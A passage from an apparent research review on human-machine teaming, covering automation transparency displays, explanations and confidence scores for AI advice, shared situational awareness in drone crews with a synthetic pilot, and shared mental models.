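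Their main example of the difference is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle. Boeing assumed MCAS was fail-safe, left it out of the crew manual and the transition training, and gave pilots no way to tell when it was active. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots fought it without being able to see or understand what it was doing.

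Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can stay hidden. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to make drivers aware of how it works. They found no guidance on when to hide automation and when to reveal it. A reasonable test is whether the user may have to step in when the machine fails. The 737 MAX pilots had to step in, while drivers hardly ever have to correct their stability control.

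A live display also differs from an explanation of one answer. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. A screen that continuously shows a drone's fuel, route and current goal discloses information for the operator to check when necessary. A message about why the agent chose that drone clarifies a single decision. The two overlap, because a planning display can include reasons, but they come from different fields. Human-factors researchers designed most of the displays for operators. Computer scientists developed many explanation techniques to help AI developers inspect their own models, and only later turned to ordinary users.

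### One drone plan at three levels

The dominant model of seeing-into transparency, known as SAT, comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) developed it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* by asking what an agent would have to show an operator to support each of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness (perception, comprehension and projection).

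Suppose an operator wants a drone to watch the north gate of a base, and the agent proposes Drone 2 although Drone 1 is closer.

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The display shows Drone 2's route to the gate, along with its fuel, speed and altitude.
- Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Drone 1 has no night camera, and the sun is about to set.
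- Level 3 covers the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. Drone 2 should arrive in six minutes and has a 90% chance of completing the watch, but this estimate relies on a three-hour-old weather report.

With Level 1 alone, the choice of Drone 2 looks like a mistake. Level 2 explains the choice, and Level 3 gives the operator a reason to check the weather. An operator who knows that fog has since covered the route can reject the plan.

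Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome, which means Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2. They expect transparency to lead operators to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong. They don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator should trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. Reading the extra information may add to the operator's workload, although the agent can save the operator some effort by calculating the projections.

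### Students choosing between plans

Mercado and colleagues tested the model with college students by adding one level at a time. In one block of missions the students saw only the basic plan, in another they also saw the agent's reasoning, and in a third they saw its projections and uncertainty as well. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that students performed best with all three levels, complying with the agent when it was right and rejecting its advice when it was wrong. This is an improvement in appropriate reliance, because students would have accepted more of the wrong plans too if the fuller display had only made the agent more persuasive.

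The kind of error probably helped, because Mercado's agent lacked outside information that the students had. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent reveals that its plan takes account of three constraints and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. Without seeing the agent's reasons, the operator might not realise that there was a better plan. Transparency would not help in this way with an error that the operator could not check independently.

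Mercado's fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two separated. Students again performed best with the most information, including the uncertainty, and again reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to decide. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues also found in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) that the interface seemed less usable when it displayed uncertainty, even though performance improved.

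Later experiments on the same kind of task mostly agree. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore and colleagues again found that people used advice about unmanned vehicles more accurately when they had more information. Letting people choose how much to see worked no better than giving everyone a fixed amount. Tatasciore and colleagues also warn that greater transparency can bias people toward agreeing with the machine.

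More detail can also undo the benefit. In two experiments by Julia Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the recommendation, the reason and how old the information was.

In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who saw only the reason chose better routes and were less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. Those who also saw the age of the information did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues think the age was hard to interpret, since an hour-old report of fog may or may not still be true. Participants reported more trust in the two conditions where they performed worse, which is another reason not to use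 trust as a measure of success.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons no longer clearly helped. They even seemed to hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Reasons may add little when users can already compare the options themselves.

### Results by task

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 17 experimental studies published by January 2021, slightly more than half of them military, and groups them by what participants had to do.

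| Task | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a machine's proposals | 6 | One study, with conflicting results | No change | More accurate decisions in three studies, no difference in one |
| Supervising a machine and stepping in | 5 | Better in some experiments, unchanged in others | Often lower, higher in one study | Often better, worse in one experiment |
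| Monitoring only | 6 | Better in one study, mostly unchanged | Mixed | One study, no difference |

All three studies that found gains in accuracy, including those by Mercado and Stowers, asked people to choose between plans for unmanned vehicles. Their agreement is good evidence about that task but weaker evidence about other kinds of advice. In an air traffic control task, participants with a more transparent adviser had fewer conflicts between aircraft. The review found no study in which people judged proposals less accurately with greater transparency, but Tatasciore describes work by Bhaskara and colleagues in which they did.

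The effect of transparency on response speed varied more. Among the studies of machine proposals, one found slower responses with more transparency, two found faster responses, and one found no difference. In another study, airline pilots checked the machine's proposed diversions less often when the display was more transparent. The display may have already given them the information they needed, or it may have made them less careful. Telling which would require knowing whether they still caught the bad proposals.

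In two of the supervision studies, drones communicated their capabilities to the operator by displaying their past, present and projected flight paths, or by sending messages asking the operator to take over particular functions. Operators had better awareness and lower workload, and they found more of the items they were searching for. But when a simple track-following robot reported what it expected to happen as well as what it detected and did, its supervisors' awareness did not improve and they reported more workload.

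In the monitoring studies, participants watched a self-driving car, an automated wingman or a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers, and did not have to correct it. There was usually no performance to measure, so these studies could not test whether transparency improves results. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues do report improved awareness in one squad-robot experiment, where participants were better at understanding the robot's reasons and predicting its future state when its display included projections. The differences were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement, unlike in Stowers's planning task, possibly because uncertainty is more useful to someone who has to choose between two plans than to someone who only watches.

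### Awareness, workload and samples

Nine of the 17 studies measured situational awareness, and the choice of measure could change the result. In one study, participants checked an agent's proposals for a mission that combined a helicopter with drones. With the more transparent display, they scored better on SAGAT, which tests what people know about the situation, but not on SART, in which people rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness. A study that used only SART could therefore miss a real gain in awareness, or report a gain when only confidence had risen.

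Even a real gain in awareness may not improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. But transparency displays mostly show information about the machine. Someone who knows exactly what a robot is doing can still miss an enemy in a window because they are focused on the robot rather than the street.

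Workload was less of a problem than Chen and colleagues had feared, increasing in only two of the 17 studies. In one, people monitoring the squad robot looked at its display for longer at a time. In the other, supervisors of the track-following robot rated physical demand higher, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. These results are encouraging, but they apply to displays that researchers had designed with some care, and one study never reported the results of its two workload questionnaires.

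The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 studies used non-experts, typically students or local residents. One study did not describe its participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues count the other four as studies of experts, but two of those used car drivers. Professional operators took part in only two studies, one with airline pilots and one with nuclear operators.

All 17 studies also compared displays that added information cumulatively, so they cannot test Chen's suggestion that Levels 1 and 3 might be enough without Level 2. Eight studies used the SAT model, but Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had applied it inconsistently, assigning the same kind of information to different levels in different interfaces. Results for "Level 2" in two experiments may therefore concern different information. Only one study used Joseph Lyons's model, which also covers what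 a robot understands about the person, and none used the model based on observability, predictability and directability.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson's (2019) nuclear study, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, is especially valuable because its three experiments tested licensed crews in a realistic control room. The experiments used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant.

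The first two experiments concerned automation that works on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protection systems, and can act without operators noticing. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the component it affected, with separate screens for detailed monitoring. Crews also received spoken information about this activity. With this information, crews responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the plant, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex.

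In the first experiment, the system reported which equipment had failed but not why, and crews did not rate their awareness any higher. In the second, spoken messages gave both the failure and its cause, and crews did rate their awareness higher. This suggests that giving the cause helps, but both results come from SART and so may reflect the crews' confidence. The improvements in detection and response time are stronger evidence because the researchers measured them directly.

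In the third experiment, an automated agent took over the procedure for starting up the plant from cold. Two extra displays showed the step the agent was executing, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Crews without these displays had to work out what the agent was doing from the state of the plant. The displays did not improve awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of the system's information.

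Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, designers could fix the problem by building the agent's information into the plant displays. Alternatively, a plant-wide agent may do too much for anyone to follow in detail. The third experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed both the kind of automation and how the displays presented it. Testing the same agent with integrated displays would separate them.

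Either way, displays that help with simple automation may not help with capable agents. Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution about extending the principle to these agents, which are the focus of most discussions of human-machine teaming.

Differences like these may explain why a quantitative summary is less favourable to transparency than the review. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. With so few studies, this result is weak evidence that transparency has no effect. An average across tasks as different as choosing a drone, starting up a reactor and watching a robot would also be hard to apply to any one of them.

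### How an explanation can persuade without informing

Explanations of individual answers have a less encouraging record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

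*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with an AI that explained itself than with no AI, but no better than people who saw the AI's answers without explanations. The benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. Vaccaro's later comparison across experiments also found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy.

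The earlier formula for the effect of switching to a machine's answer, s × (r − p), shows why greater acceptance need not improve accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises s, the share of disagreements in which the person switches, by an amount Δ without making the person any more selective. With r as the machine's accuracy and p as the person's:

extra accuracy from the explanation = Δ × (r − p)

If the explanation raises switching from 40% to 60% of disagreements, the result depends entirely on which partner is better.

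| Machine alone | Person alone | Together, advice only | Together, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 76% | 74% |

An explanation that only persuades people to accept the machine's answers therefore appears useful in any experiment where the machine is more accurate than the participants. Bansal and colleagues noticed that explanations in earlier research had improved results only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. People in those studies would have done better still by accepting every answer the AI gave.

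An informative explanation helps the user tell whether the machine is right. When machine and person are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree in 32 of 100 cases, and each is right in 16 of those. If an explanation raised the rate of switching to the machine's answer from 40% to 60% only in the 16 cases where the machine was right, accuracy would rise by about 3 points. For that to happen, the explanation has to look different when the machine is wrong, and the user has to be able to recognise the difference. An operator who knows that a technician repaired Drone 1's camera this morning can recognise that the explanation "Drone 1's camera is broken" is wrong. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive may not help users spot errors, because the AI can highlight words for a wrong answer just as easily.

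Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost anything, which makes it more important to distinguish explanations that inform people from those that only persuade them. In a 2026 experiment on GPT-4's explanations of its own answers, people's confidence in predicting the model rose much more than their accuracy, as one would expect if the explanations persuaded more than they informed.

Explanations may still matter for reasons other than accuracy. Verhagen's experiments on morally sensitive decisions suggest that people take on more moral responsibility when an agent explains the possible consequences. In other simulations, Verhagen found that the effects of transparency and explanations depended on how much the person and the agent relied on each other. An explanation that helps someone decide whether to accept advice may therefore work differently in a team that has to act together.

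### Telling users when the machine may be wrong

Another approach is to tell users how likely each answer is to be wrong. Most AI systems can produce a confidence score, but the score doesn't show why an answer might be wrong, and people often misinterpret probabilities. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence scores with information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses.

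The researchers recruited 272 people online to predict whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict when the AI would be wrong. This model sorted individuals into groups with similar characteristics, and the researchers calculated how often the AI was right about each group.

Each participant made 10 practice predictions and then 40 for a bonus, and learned after every one whether it was right. Some worked without AI. The others saw the AI's predictions in one of four forms:

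- the prediction alone
- the prediction, after an initial explanation that the AI was 80% accurate
- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it
- the prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals.

People performed better with some information about the AI's performance than with none. Confidence scores and accuracy for similar individuals both helped them judge when to follow the AI, though the latter seemed slightly better. This result is more useful than a general rise in acceptance because it concerns whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

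The design limits how far the result applies. Behzad and colleagues chose the 40 cases so that the AI was wrong on 8, and both kinds of information gave a warning on four of those errors and false reassurance on the other four. Someone who accepted every prediction would get 32 right, and someone who overrode only the four errors that carried warnings would get 36. The choice of cases therefore determined the possible benefit, which in practice would depend on how well a system can detect its own weaknesses. The second model was only 66% accurate at predicting the AI's errors. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so comparisons with it are weaker than those among the other four groups, to which they assigned people at random.

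Showing a system's confidence can also make people accept more or less of its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who saw that the Recommender was less confident rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also accepted less of its right advice, took longer to decide and reported more workload. They were no more accurate than students who never saw the confidence information. The information made them more cautious without helping them enough to tell good advice from bad, much as an explanation can make people more accepting without helping them enough to do so.

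### Grades by task

Designers can easily put more information on a screen, so the production link here concerns whether that information helps users understand the machine or the situation better.

| Kind of transparency | User's task | Production link | Performance link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and projections for a plan | Judging proposals | Thin | Conditional |
| Activity of individual automatic functions | Supervising | Thin | Conditional |
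| Activity of an agent that runs a whole process | Supervising | Thin | Thin |
| State and reasoning of a robot or vehicle | Monitoring only | Thin | Thin |
| Confidence, uncertainty or known weaknesses | Judging proposals | Thin | Thin |
| Explanation of a single answer | Judging advice | Thin | Thin |

Several experiments by different teams found that people made more accurate decisions when an agent's plans were transparent, but nearly all the evidence concerns non-experts choosing between unmanned vehicles. The benefit is most plausible where users know something that the agent doesn't. There is also good evidence from licensed crews for making individual automatic functions transparent, but it comes from one research programme. A test with a plant-wide agent failed to repeat the result, which clearly limits how far it applies.

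Rows are graded thin for different reasons. Few studies have tested how displays for plant-wide agents and for monitoring affect performance, so better designs could still prove useful. Many studies have tested explanations of single answers, but these explanations have not consistently improved on the advice alone. Experiments that record how often people accept right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation, could change that grade, but more experiments comparing an explained answer with no answer would not.

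## Shared situational awareness and communication

A transparent display helps one operator understand one machine. In a larger team, each member sees only part of the situation, so someone has to pass the right information to the right person in time. In 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald failed to give way to the merchant ship ACX Crystal, and the two collided. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, attributes this to poor communication between two teams on the destroyer, one on the bridge and the other in the Combat Information Centre.

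### When a team knows enough but shares little

A navigator, a pilot and a photographer fly a surveillance drone together. The navigator needs to know the route and the altitude and speed limits near each target, the pilot needs to know the drone's heading and fuel, and the photographer needs to know the camera settings. Suppose each of them needs ten facts, but only three are common to all of them: the next target, and the altitude and speed for the photograph.

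The team's situational awareness is complete if each member knows the ten facts their own job requires, even though the team uses 24 facts and any two members have only three in common. Sending everyone all 24 would give each person 14 more facts to read without helping them do their job.

Shared situational awareness concerns only the three common facts, but errors in them can be serious. If the photographer sets the camera for 2,000 feet while the pilot flies at 3,000, the photograph may be useless even if both are right about everything else. The three members can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they all believe the next target is a bridge when headquarters has changed it to a road junction.

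Temporary teams find it especially hard to maintain shared situational awareness. The National Academies point out that people on these teams may join at different times, use different terms and hold different security clearances, and often don't know one another well enough to judge what a teammate needs to hear.

### What it means for a machine to be aware

A machine can have situational awareness in a limited, practical sense. According to the National Academies, an AI teammate may need to keep track of the task and its surroundings, the state of its human teammates, and its own performance and limits. They call the last self-awareness, but add that it does not imply consciousness. A drone program that requests help when fog degrades its camera image has self-awareness in this sense.

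Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, make a useful distinction between a person's mental model, a machine's stored representation, and whether the actions of the two are compatible. Researchers can compare the first two directly for simple facts. They list what both partners need to know, pause the task, question the person, read the machine's values from its log, and check both against the truth. Then:

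shared awareness = facts that both have right / facts that both need

If the operator is right about eight of ten facts, the machine is right about nine, and both are right about seven, their shared awareness score is 70%. Counting agreement alone would also give credit for facts that both got wrong in the same way.

Checking a machine's logs works best for perception, the lowest of Endsley's three levels. A log may contain the correct battery charge without showing whether the program treats it as too low to get home. To test comprehension and projection, researchers could ask the machine for a forecast or see whether it changes its plan. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seo and colleagues that inferred mismatches between team members' models from their actions in simulated healthcare. That method requires a detailed model of the task, which is much easier to write for a simulation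 than for a real hospital ward.

Some theorists doubt that people and machines can share awareness. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that it requires three things autonomous systems lack: the ability to respond in enough different ways to match the variety of situations they meet, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and feedback that works like pain or pleasure. The argument is conceptual and depends on a demanding definition of shared awareness, under which both partners must be rational agents that understand a situation in similar ways. A pilot and a program can still have the same correct value for altitude, which may be all a particular task requires. The first two requirements are also abilities that engineers can improve and test.

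### Awareness in each member or between them

For Endsley, a team is aware if each of its members is, and shared displays and conversation are ways of informing them. Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies teams, thinks a team's awareness lies in what its members do together. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), Cooke, Gorman and colleagues argue that a team's thinking is an activity, and that researchers should study it at the level of the team and in its context.

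These accounts lead to different measures. On Endsley's account, researchers first work out what each role needs to know, then question each member separately. One method, SAGAT, freezes the simulation to ask the questions. Another, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), keeps the simulation running. Operators accept a question when they have time for it, and researchers record how long they take to answer correctly. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), a guide for military testers, reports that both methods predict performance to a similar extent. Ratings of one's own awareness predict it weakly or not at all.

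In 2006 Jamie Gorman, Cooke and a colleague proposed a measure called Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams, or CAST, in a paper later reprinted as *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (2017). Cooke's account requires something to change, so experimenters introduce a "roadblock", such as a new target or a broken communication channel, and check whether the members who need to respond notice it and act together in time. If a new target appears on the navigator's screen, the navigator has to tell the pilot, and the pilot and photographer have to agree on a height and speed. The photographer doesn't need to see the navigator's screen.

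A team can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose all three members know a storm is coming, but each expects someone else to change the route. They would answer the SAGAT questions about the storm perfectly but fail the roadblock. If instead the navigator and pilot steer around the storm without telling the photographer, the team passes the roadblock. The photographer's ignorance lowers the team's SAGAT score only if the photographer's job required knowing about the storm.

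Freezing a task to ask questions is rarely possible outside a simulator, and the answers do not show whether people will use what they know. CAST avoids the interruption, but a team may fail a roadblock because its pilot flies badly, even though everyone knew what to do. For this reason, Green and colleagues advise against inferring awareness from performance. Counting messages cannot replace these methods. Josten accepts communication as evidence of team thinking only if it contains relevant information, another member takes it up, and it changes the team's understanding or plans.

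Green and colleagues suggest a measure that combines elements of both approaches. Commanders already list the most important facts that soldiers should report. If a sensor operator could find 50 such facts during an exercise, testers could count how many the operator reports, how many of the reports are accurate, and how quickly they reach others. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it wouldn't require stopping the exercise.

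### A machine pilot in a crew of three

Cooke and colleagues put a machine into a real three-member team. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the main experiment and two that prepared for it. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is the journal article that reports the main results.

The team flew a simulated drone over a series of targets. For each target, the navigator told the pilot where to go and what limits applied. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer told the others when there was a good picture. They communicated only by text chat. A team began each 40-minute mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, missed targets and slow photography.

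One of the preparatory experiments compared ten teams that used text with ten that used voice. Recipients opened messages an average of 10.5 seconds after they arrived. The voice teams scored higher on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shorter delays were associated with higher scores, which fits the idea that timing matters, although better teams may just read their messages sooner.

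In the other, all the pilots were people, but the researchers told the navigators and photographers in half of the 20 teams that their pilot was a computer. The belief made almost no difference to team scores, which averaged 256 with the supposed computer and 259 without it. Teammates of the supposed computer liked their pilot more. They also gave more suggestions (696 against 511), which Cooke and colleagues read as a wish to control the automation, but the overall difference was not significant. The deception may have been weak, since 90% of those teammates said afterwards they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question may have prompted that answer.

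For the main experiment, the US Air Force Research Laboratory supplied a real machine pilot, a program of about 2,400 rules with a vocabulary of 58,000 words, built on a model of human memory and thought. Thirty teams each flew five missions. The pilot was the program in ten teams, a novice in another ten, and a trained experimenter in the remaining ten. The experimenter followed a script to ask for and pass on information at the right moments. The 70 participants came from Arizona State University.

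| Average result | Machine pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission to last | 5.5 to 5.8 | 14.2 to 7.4 | 17.9 to 12.7 |
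| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Teams with expert pilots had significantly higher team scores than teams with the machine or novice pilots. The machine teams scored 44 points higher than the novice teams (d of about 0.47), but this difference was not significant. McNeese and colleagues conclude that teams with the machine performed as well as all-human teams at the mission level but handled targets less efficiently. However, an experiment with ten teams per group can easily miss a real difference.

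The comparison also makes the machine look better than it was. In four of its 50 missions, the program stopped responding to its teammates even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. Cooke and colleagues treated those team scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. The average of 293 therefore describes roughly how the teams did when the program was working, and is too optimistic for a commander who has to depend on the program.

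Researchers measured awareness by whether teams overcame roadblocks. The odds of overcoming a roadblock (the number overcome for each one failed) were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the machine. The machine teams did somewhat worse than the novice teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues observe that the awareness results mirror the performance results. This is partly because the measures overlap, since a team that photographs a newly added target both overcomes a roadblock and completes part of its mission. So the similarity is weak evidence that awareness caused the better scores.

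### Who volunteered information

Team researchers distinguish pushing information (giving it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). Pushing saves time if the sender correctly anticipates what a teammate needs. In the main experiment, teams with expert pilots gave the most status updates and those with the machine gave the fewest. Questions about others' status became less frequent with practice in the novice and expert teams, but not in the machine teams. One would expect such a decline if members were learning to anticipate one another.

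Cooke and colleagues describe the machine teams as asking for information more than they volunteered it, but their published counts do not fit that description well. Those teams gave about 15 updates per mission and asked fewer than six questions. They both volunteered and asked less than the other teams. Repeated requests were more common with the machine, but still averaged less than one per mission.

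In the experiment in which some teams believed their pilot was a computer, teams that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower (a correlation of −0.34). With only 20 teams, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that sending more messages improves performance.

### Poor awareness or poor language

In 120 test runs with simple programs as its teammates, the machine averaged 889 points as a pilot, more than the novices' average in the experiment. With two people it averaged 608, so flying was not its main problem. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novices', which suggests it flew some missions well and others very badly.

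The program's limited grasp of language could explain much of this. It could not understand the range of messages that people naturally write, so the researchers gave participants a template of phrases to use. People who have to fit every message into a template may send fewer updates, whatever they know about their teammate's needs, and may repeat themselves when the program fails to respond. Poor awareness of what teammates needed could produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

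The experts' teams had clearly better awareness than the others, but the difference between the machine's teams and the novices' teams was not significant. The experts' advantage can't be attributed to communication alone, because they also flew better, knew the task and followed a script for exchanging information. Having experts fly without the script would show how much it contributed. To test how much of the machine's difficulty came from restricted language, novice human pilots could be given the machine's template.

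### Training people to coordinate

A later experiment on the same kind of task removed the language problem by having an experimenter play the autonomous agent. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, first published in 2021, Johnson, Demir and colleagues gave one of three kinds of training to 30 teams, each made up of two participants and an experimenter. In coordination training, one member modelled the timely exchange of information in the hope that the others would pick up the habit. Trust-calibration training emphasised the agent's limitations. The remaining teams received control training.

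Teams with coordination training communicated and performed better when parts of the system failed. According to a companion paper, *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, they were also more likely to overcome failures in the agent's reasoning. All three groups asked questions equally often, and asked fewer as time went on.

This is better evidence than the comparison of pilots because the study varied the training. Trust-calibration training, by contrast, appeared to maintain people's trust in the agent, but teams that received it performed no better than the control group. The sample was small, with 30 teams divided among three conditions, and the companion paper calls for further work on how far the training changes what teams say. A person played the agent, so the result shows what training can achieve with a machine that communicates unusually well. Training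 may help less if the real machine cannot use the information that people volunteer.

### How often a machine should speak

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested how often a machine should volunteer advice. Participants played a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* with a robotic teammate that used a language model to give them feedback. The researchers varied the task's difficulty and set the feedback to one of four levels, from inactive to "superactive". As tasks became harder for people, participants more strongly preferred a teammate that offered frequent help. But when a task was too hard for the language model as well, the superactive version sent noisy and inaccurate messages, which could reduce the team's performance because people had to work harder to interpret them.

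A simple calculation shows why the same habit can help or hurt. Let p be the chance that an unrequested message is right, b the seconds a right message saves, w the seconds a wrong one wastes, and c the seconds it takes to read either. Then:

average time saved per message = p × b − (1 − p) × w − c

Suppose that a correct message saves 20 seconds, a wrong one wastes 10, and reading either takes 3. If 80% of messages are correct, each saves the team 11 seconds on average. If only 40% are correct, each loses the team a second on average, and sending more of them wastes more time. The break-even point is about 43%. Messages to a busy operator need to be correct more often, because reading them takes attention from other work. A correct message saves no time if the operator already knows what it says.

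People also don't necessarily perform better with the teammate they prefer. The *Overcooked* result on difficult tasks is evidence of preference, unlike the warning about noisy messages, which concerns team performance. A designer who relied only on users' preferences could build a machine that sends too many messages.

### Language models as teammates

Current language models have much less trouble understanding ordinary sentences than the machine pilot did. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) describes AI moving from a tool to an active teammate that contributes to a group's social and intellectual work. But fluent language does not guarantee that teammates understand one another. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models did less than people to establish common ground in conversation, for example by asking what someone means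 or confirming that they have understood. The models tended to write as if they and the other person already understood each other.

Language-model agents can also share files with their human colleagues, which gives everyone access to the same information. Suppose a team records a plan to test a drug at three doses, then drops the highest dose in a meeting. An agent that reads the old plan the next morning may analyse the wrong experiment, even though it has the same document as everyone else. Lindley and colleagues argue that collaborators need to know what a plan contains, whether it still applies, and why. They cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving agents background files raised computing costs and did not generally improve their success.

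Lindley and colleagues base their framework on earlier research, two studies of working teams and their own experience with a shared repository. One study used interviews, observed sessions and chat transcripts to follow four members of a scientific team between March and June 2026. Case studies like this can reveal problems that a 40-minute simulation would miss, because real plans change over weeks, but they cannot show whether better shared awareness would have improved the science. Lindley and colleagues note that they have not yet tested the framework.

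### What has been added since 2022

In 2022 the National Academies considered team awareness well studied in human teams and cited several studies in which team or shared awareness predicted performance. For teams that include AI, they listed five research gaps: how to improve people's awareness of the AI, how to improve shared awareness, whether the AI's awareness of people helps coordination, whether its awareness of its own limits helps, and how to build AI that can model a complex situation. They also asked how much shared awareness different tasks require.

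The *Overcooked* experiment has since added evidence about when a machine's messages help. Much of the other new work is conceptual, including the framework by Lindley and colleagues and the argument by Humr and colleagues that machines cannot share awareness. In October 2026, Josten reviewed 51 publications on remote ship operations and related fields and found that researchers still define and measure team cognition inconsistently. Josten calls for longer studies in real operations that test whether changing a team's awareness has any effect. It is still unclear how much a person and a machine need to share.

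| Quality | Production link | Performance link |
|---|---|---|
| Team situational awareness | Thin | Thin |
| Shared situational awareness between person and machine | Untested | Thin |
| Proactive communication | Thin | Thin |

An expert teammate and coordination training both helped teams overcome unexpected problems, which is some evidence that such interventions can produce team awareness. But researchers inferred awareness from success at those problems rather than measuring it separately. No suitable experiment tested whether a design increased shared awareness, meaning the overlap between what a person knew and what a machine had recorded. The evidence that such overlap would improve performance comes from correlations in human teams.

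Proactive communication has better support, because researchers have varied it experimentally and measured what teams achieved. The results are consistent with one another if the benefit depends on messages being accurate, timely and relevant to the recipient. The evidence is still graded thin because there are only three experiments, the two on drones come from overlapping groups of researchers, and none tested trained operators with a real machine. Repeating the coordination training with professional drone crews and a current language model as the pilot would address the last two problems.

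## Shared mental models

A drone pilot who understands the photographer's job can report the altitude before the photographer asks. In 1990 the psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas observed that expert teams often coordinate with little or no talk, and suggested that their members share a mental model. A mental model is the knowledge a person uses to explain how something works and predict what it will do. Team members share a mental model when they have the same or compatible knowledge of the task, the equipment and one another.

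The knowledge in a mental model lasts longer than situational awareness. Awareness that a drone's battery is at 20% is soon out of date, but knowledge of how far the drone can fly on 20% is part of a mental model and may stay true for months. Two crew members who both know that range will both expect the drone to turn back when they see the gauge. For this reason, *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats shared mental models as the main way a team reaches shared awareness.

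A shared model also differs from a user's own model of a machine. A player who learns that the assembly-line AI Marvin fails on blue squares has a good model of Marvin, but Marvin's program stores nothing about the player.

### Agreeing and being right

A team's mental models can be similar without being accurate, or the reverse. Similarity is how closely the members' models match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match the truth, which researchers usually take from an expert.

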